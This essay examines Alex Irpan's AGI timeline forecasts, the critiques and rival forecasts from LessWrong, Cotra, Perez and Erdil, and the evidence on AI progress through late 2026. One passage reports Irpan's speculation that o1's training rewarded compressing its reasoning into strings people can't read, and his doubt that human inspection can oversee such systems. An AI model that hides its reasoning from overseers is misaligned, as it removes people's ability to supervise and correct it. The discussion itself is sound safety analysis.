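With a 30% weight on scaling, the totals match Irpan's 2024 forecast, so his reasoning can produce his numbers. Nearly all the early probability comes from scaling, and the later dates depend heavily on what happens if scaling fails.

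The example's weight on the scaling hypothesis seems too low, because Irpan wrote that the hypothesis was "more likely to be true", which suggests at least 50%. At 50%, the median in the example falls to about 2040. To keep it at 2045, the chance of AGI by then without scaling would have to drop from 31% to 5%.

His figure for 2035 is harder to reconcile with that remark. If scaling has at least a 50% chance of being enough, and the total chance of AGI by 2035 is 25%, then the chance of AGI by 2035 if scaling is enough can be at most 50%. Irpan would have to think that even if scaling works, there is at least a 50% chance that AGI takes more than eleven years, which is hard to square with "I don't think it'll take that long". He may have meant only that scaling had become more plausible, or that it would work in principle but might run into shortages of data, chips or money.

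Irpan's near-term odds could rise without changing his median if he mainly learned how quickly scaling could produce AGI. Greater confidence that scaling is enough should instead raise the chance of AGI by every date, including 2045. Suppose he had already given scaling a 30% weight in 2020, but thought that even if it worked, the chances of AGI by 2028, 2035 and 2045 were only 6%, 17% and 90%. Combined with the table's odds for the case where new ideas are needed, these give totals of about 3%, 8% and 49%, almost exactly his 2020 forecast adjusted for four years without AGI. Raising the chances if scaling works to 30%, 75% and 95% then gives the 2024 forecast, with hardly any change in the total for 2045.

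The commercial success of ChatGPT fits this explanation, since it brought forward the money for larger models. The ease of adding intent fits too, because it removed a step that Irpan had expected to take much longer. But he also said the evidence had made scaling more credible, which should have moved his median unless he had grown more pessimistic about the alternative. He might have had reason to, because if most researchers concentrate on scaling Transformers and scaling then fails, other ideas will have had less attention. He didn't make this argument, though. Since he picked his dates by intuition and mostly in steps of five years, a median of 2045 instead of 2040 is a small inconsistency, but the 25% for 2035 is a larger one.

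### After January 2024

In August 2024, when he announced his move to AI safety, Irpan wrote that there was "a low chance" of the current paradigm reaching superhuman AI. This fits a 30% weight on scaling better than a 50% weight. It isn't conclusive, because superhuman AI is a higher bar than AGI as he defines it, and he could consistently expect scaling to reach AGI but not superhuman AI. He did expect superhuman AI within his lifetime.

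Irpan put the chance of AI wrecking everything at around 2%. That was higher than he was comfortable with, and he thought it was large enough to be worth working on. Developers kept models behaving as intended mainly by watching them closely, testing small examples and having people inspect the results. He doubted that this would work for systems whose answers people can't judge, or for systems that produce millions of items a second.

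By the end of the year, o1 had added to his concern. Irpan imagined two equally capable AGI systems, one trained mostly on examples with some reinforcement learning at the end, and the other mostly by reinforcement learning and search. He guessed that the first was 5 to 50 times more likely to be aligned, meaning it would do what people intend. He declined to give absolute odds. Taken literally, a ratio of at least 5 would limit the second system's chance of being aligned to 20% at most, since no probability can exceed 100%, but he probably meant the figures more loosely.

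Irpan was reacting partly to reports that o1's summarised reasoning sometimes switched into Chinese or Sanskrit. He speculated that training o1 to finish its thinking within a limited length had rewarded it for packing information into strings that people can't read. The method that might allow scaling to continue could therefore also make models harder to supervise.

In *eleven years*, an August post marking his blog's anniversary, Irpan (2026) wrote that AI was still doing "increasingly concerning things, without obvious signs of slowing down". By his January 2024 reasoning, such continued progress should raise the odds of an early AGI, but he gave no new dates.

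## How have others judged the forecasts, then and since?

Readers on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and forecasting, objected to the shape of Irpan's 2020 forecast, the role he gave to compute, and his definition of AGI.

### The objections of 2020

One commenter thought it odd to give AGI a 10% chance over fifteen years and then 40% over the next ten, because this implied a fairly strong view of how the next twenty years would go. The commenter would have put the chance of AGI within fifteen years well above 10%. Irpan had already admitted that his 2015 forecast was too skewed, but someone in the same exchange replied that he hadn't corrected it enough.

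The shape of Irpan's 2020 forecast looks less odd when his dates are compared as ratios. His 10%, 50% and 90% dates were 15, 25 and 50 years away, so the 50% date was 1.7 times as far off as the 10% date, and the 90% date was twice as far off as the 50% date. Someone unsure whether AGI is half or twice as hard as it looks would give similarly spaced dates. The remaining objection is to Irpan being 90% sure that AGI was more than 15 years away. He had described a way it could come sooner and called it unlikely, but didn't say how unlikely.

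Irpan's 2024 forecast, which gave a 25% chance by 2035 and a nearly constant rate per year, is much closer to what the commenter wanted. Irpan didn't present it as a reply. He had no LessWrong account and read only the posts people sent him.

Another commenter couldn't see how Irpan could credit compute with 65% of progress but give AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. The commenter expected that by then a dollar would buy 20 to 100 times more compute and training budgets would have grown a thousandfold. The commenter suspected that Irpan was giving too much weight to the computing power of the human brain, but Irpan had rejected forecasts based on the brain.

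A better reply is that we can't work out how much progress AGI needs from compute's share of that progress. Multiplied together, the commenter's figures give 20,000 to 100,000 times more compute, or 4.3 to 5 factors of ten. If that is 65% of progress, better algorithms add another 2.3 to 2.7 factors of ten, for a total of about 7 or 8. AGI by 2035 is then likely if AGI needs six factors of ten beyond GPT-3 and unlikely if it needs twelve, and Irpan's 65% is compatible with both.

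The commenter may have underestimated compute, though. If training compute doubles every six months, the rate Ho and colleagues cite, it grows that much in seven or eight years instead of fifteen. In 2024 Irpan raised compute's share to 80% and his odds for 2035 to 25%. Both changes were in the direction the commenter had argued for.

The complaint that "95% of economically valuable work" is ambiguous is harder to answer. A commenter pointed out that most work two hundred years ago was farming, and that machines now do more than 95% of it, yet farming takes nowhere near 95% of today's spending. The commenter asked whether Irpan meant that 95% of GDP would go on compute, that 95% of people would be out of work, or that computers would do 95% of today's jobs. They suggested a clear test, spending on compute at twenty times all wages, but doubted that the economy would ever meet it, even with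 AI far better than people.

Irpan's definition avoids part of the problem because it concerns what AI can do rather than who does the work or how much anyone spends on it. He blurs this a little in his 2024 clarification by referring to AIs that "did" 95% of the work. He also doesn't specify whether he means today's work or the work of the year in question. When machines take over a task, it usually gets cheaper, and people move to other tasks, which then make up more of the valuable work. AI could therefore improve for decades without reaching 95% of each year's own work. It would reach that share sooner if the standard were the work people did in 2020, which someone could at least list.

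### Fourteen other timelines

A commenter who worked on Elicit, a tool for drawing probability distributions, plotted Irpan's numbers and found that this made their odd shape much more obvious. Others wanted to see more plots like it. Within days, Ngo, Kokotajlo and Pace posted *Forecasting Thread*, asking LessWrong users to draw their own timelines for human-level AGI and giving Irpan's curves as the example.

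In *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, Amanda Ngo combined fourteen people's forecast curves, weighting each by the votes for its comment, and got a median of June 2047, close to Irpan's 2045. This is weak support for Irpan, because the individual medians ran from 2030 to some time after 2100 and votes measure only what readers liked. The combined curve peaked much earlier than its median, in November 2033, because several participants thought that scaling up GPT-3 might be enough for AGI. Irpan's 2020 forecast has no such early peak.

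Ngo shared the combined figures mostly out of curiosity and warned that people had answered different questions. Tim Dettmers defined AGI as a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. A user called datscilly required AGI to pass a type of Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in conversation that it is human. Rohin Shah forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

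Ethan Perez arrived at his forecast quite differently from Irpan. He took AGI to mean a single model that can see, talk, act and reason, and he gave a 25% chance that developers would reach it by scaling and combining existing techniques. They would first need a language model with human-level ability, then vision, then the ability to act, for example by navigating web pages. Perez gave these steps odds of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2:

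3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4

Perez's median times for the steps were 2.5, 4 and 2 years, which puts this kind of AGI around 2029. He gave the other 75% of his probability to cases where the field would need breakthroughs. He thought those were too hard to predict, so he spread 60 percentage points evenly over the years to 2100 and left 15 for later or never.

The median on Perez's plot was 2046, again close to Irpan's, but this was partly a software artifact. His stated assumptions don't reach 50% until about 2054, and he found that Elicit's smoothing had turned the flat part of his curve into a declining one. When the Elicit team replaced that part with datscilly's forecast, the median moved to 2040. Perez thought the new curve represented his beliefs better, but he worried that it counted the scaling route twice.

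Perez's odds were also guesses, but a critic could see which one to dispute. After feedback from Adam Gleave, Perez raised his probability of no AGI before 2100 from 5% to 15%. In 2024, Irpan gave no such odds for his two hypotheses about scaling.

### Cotra's estimate from the brain

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that relied on the kind of argument Irpan had rejected. She estimated how much computation a human brain does, how large a model would have to be to match it, and how much compute it would take to train that model with 2020 algorithms. She then compared this requirement with what a developer could afford in each future year, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Because the requirement was so uncertain, she combined several estimates of it, including one based on all the computation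 animal brains had done during evolution.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra gives the results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Spreading Irpan's 2020 probabilities evenly between his dates gives a 14% chance of AGI by 2036 and 58% by 2050.

Cotra's detailed model and Irpan's gut feeling gave nearly the same early odds, but they were not independent, since Irpan thanks Cotra for comments on a draft of his post. Cotra also had to choose between the two conflicting scaling laws that Irpan compared, and like him she leaned towards Kaplan's. Her model left plenty of room for judgment, and she considered medians anywhere from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

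### Reactions to the 2024 forecast

The 2020 post had 12,426 views in its first year (Irpan 2021, *Six years*). The 2024 post had 15,837 after seven months, more than anything else he wrote that year. His post on o1 had 5,230 after eight months (Irpan 2025, *Ten years*). Irpan thinks his view counts depend heavily on who reshares a post, so they aren't evidence that readers agreed with him.

Some people had called Irpan's 10% chance within five years crazily high and others crazily low, and expert opinion was just as divided. In November 2023, two months before his post, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues debated in *AI Timelines* when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch AI, gave 40. Irpan's median was about 21 years, but his target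 also included physical work.

Kokotajlo thought that training mostly on short tasks, with a small amount of training on long ones, would be enough. He also expected AI to get there while companies could still greatly increase their compute by spending more. Cotra thought it would probably happen later, when further growth in compute would depend on expanding the chip industry. She also thought that models were still poor at learning from examples within a conversation, and that turning a capable model into a useful product had been slower than she expected.

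Erdil's reasoning was the most like Irpan's. He gave a 50% chance that compute-based forecasts captured most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly agree with Cotra. Otherwise he saw no clear route to AGI and expected a long wait. If the chance of AGI within forty years were 85% in the first case, it would have to be only 15% in the second for his overall chance to be 50%. Irpan's median was much earlier and for a harder target, so he must have been surer of scaling or more hopeful about the alternatives.

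Irpan no longer saw transfer learning as an obstacle, but Cotra and Erdil expected no large improvement in it over the next few years. All three participants said they would move their dates much closer if they saw substantial progress, such as an AI that mastered one genre of video game and then quickly learned another.

### How 10% by 2028 looks in December 2026

In January 2024, Irpan gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Nearly three of those five years have passed without AGI, so someone who accepted his forecast and had learned nothing else since would now put the chance at between 4% and 5%. An estimate of 10% today would be justified only if other evidence since January 2024 had roughly doubled the odds.

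METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025.

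Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already found that rate and argued that it suggested a median of three years to AGI. It also predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet. At this rate, time horizons would reach roughly 3,500 hours by the end of 2028, or well over a year of full-time work.

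But most employers want more than a 50% success rate, and a lot of work has no answer that a computer can check. METR also tested models on tasks that require judgment. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

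Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts.

The scores are rising quickly, though. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme in October. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. That score doesn't mean it could do 82% of the job, because someone still has to find and fix the errors in each piece of work.

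AI may also help fix these weaknesses by speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

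Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back. Irpan's view that 80% of progress comes from compute supports this doubt, since extra research labour doesn't by itself supply more chips.

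Physical work is further behind. Driving is one of the physical jobs AI does best. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis, they have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure. Many other physical jobs, such as work in homes and on building sites, are less regular than driving.

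Recent forecasts mostly exclude physical work or don't mention it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human experts much sooner, largely because of its progress in mathematics. Erdil remains more cautious, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, he gave much earlier dates than he had in 2023.

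| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What AI has to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | January 2024 | Match people at 95% of valuable work, including physical work | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2045 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | Be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 50% by about 2063 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Become better than any human expert through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | About 20% before 2029 |
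| Erdil | November 2026 | Automate all work | 50% by 2040 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Match the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November 2026 | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

Erdil was the most sceptical of the three in 2023, and his median for full automation is now five years earlier than Irpan's for AGI. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes earlier swings in opinion: short timelines became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models, fell out of favour during 2025, and returned suddenly in early 2026. It argues that AI had simply kept getting a bit more useful every month.

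Irpan's 10% by 2028 still seems reasonable for AGI as he defines it, though it now looks too low for computer work alone. Multiplying Erdil's 20% chance of expert-level AI before 2029 by a 50% chance that robots master physical work by then gives 10%. The 50% is generous, but Patel would probably start from a higher figure than 20%.

### Why one outcome can't settle it

Irpan thought AGI was unlikely to arrive by the end of 2028, giving it a 10% chance. People may still call his forecast right if AGI arrives by then and wrong if it doesn't.

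A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. Suppose a sceptic gave AGI by 2028 a 1% chance, Irpan gave it 10% and a third forecaster gave it 50%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the sceptic over Irpan by only 99 to 90, which barely distinguishes them, and favours Irpan over the third forecaster by 90 to 50. If it does arrive, the evidence counts heavily against the sceptic, favouring Irpan by ten to one, and favours the third forecaster over Irpan by five to one.

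It would take many of Irpan's 10% forecasts, on unrelated questions, to test whether they come true about 10% of the time. Even if 10% was the right probability for each, there would be a 12% chance that none of twenty came true. His forecasts of 2015, 2020 and 2024 can't provide this test because they all concern the same event.
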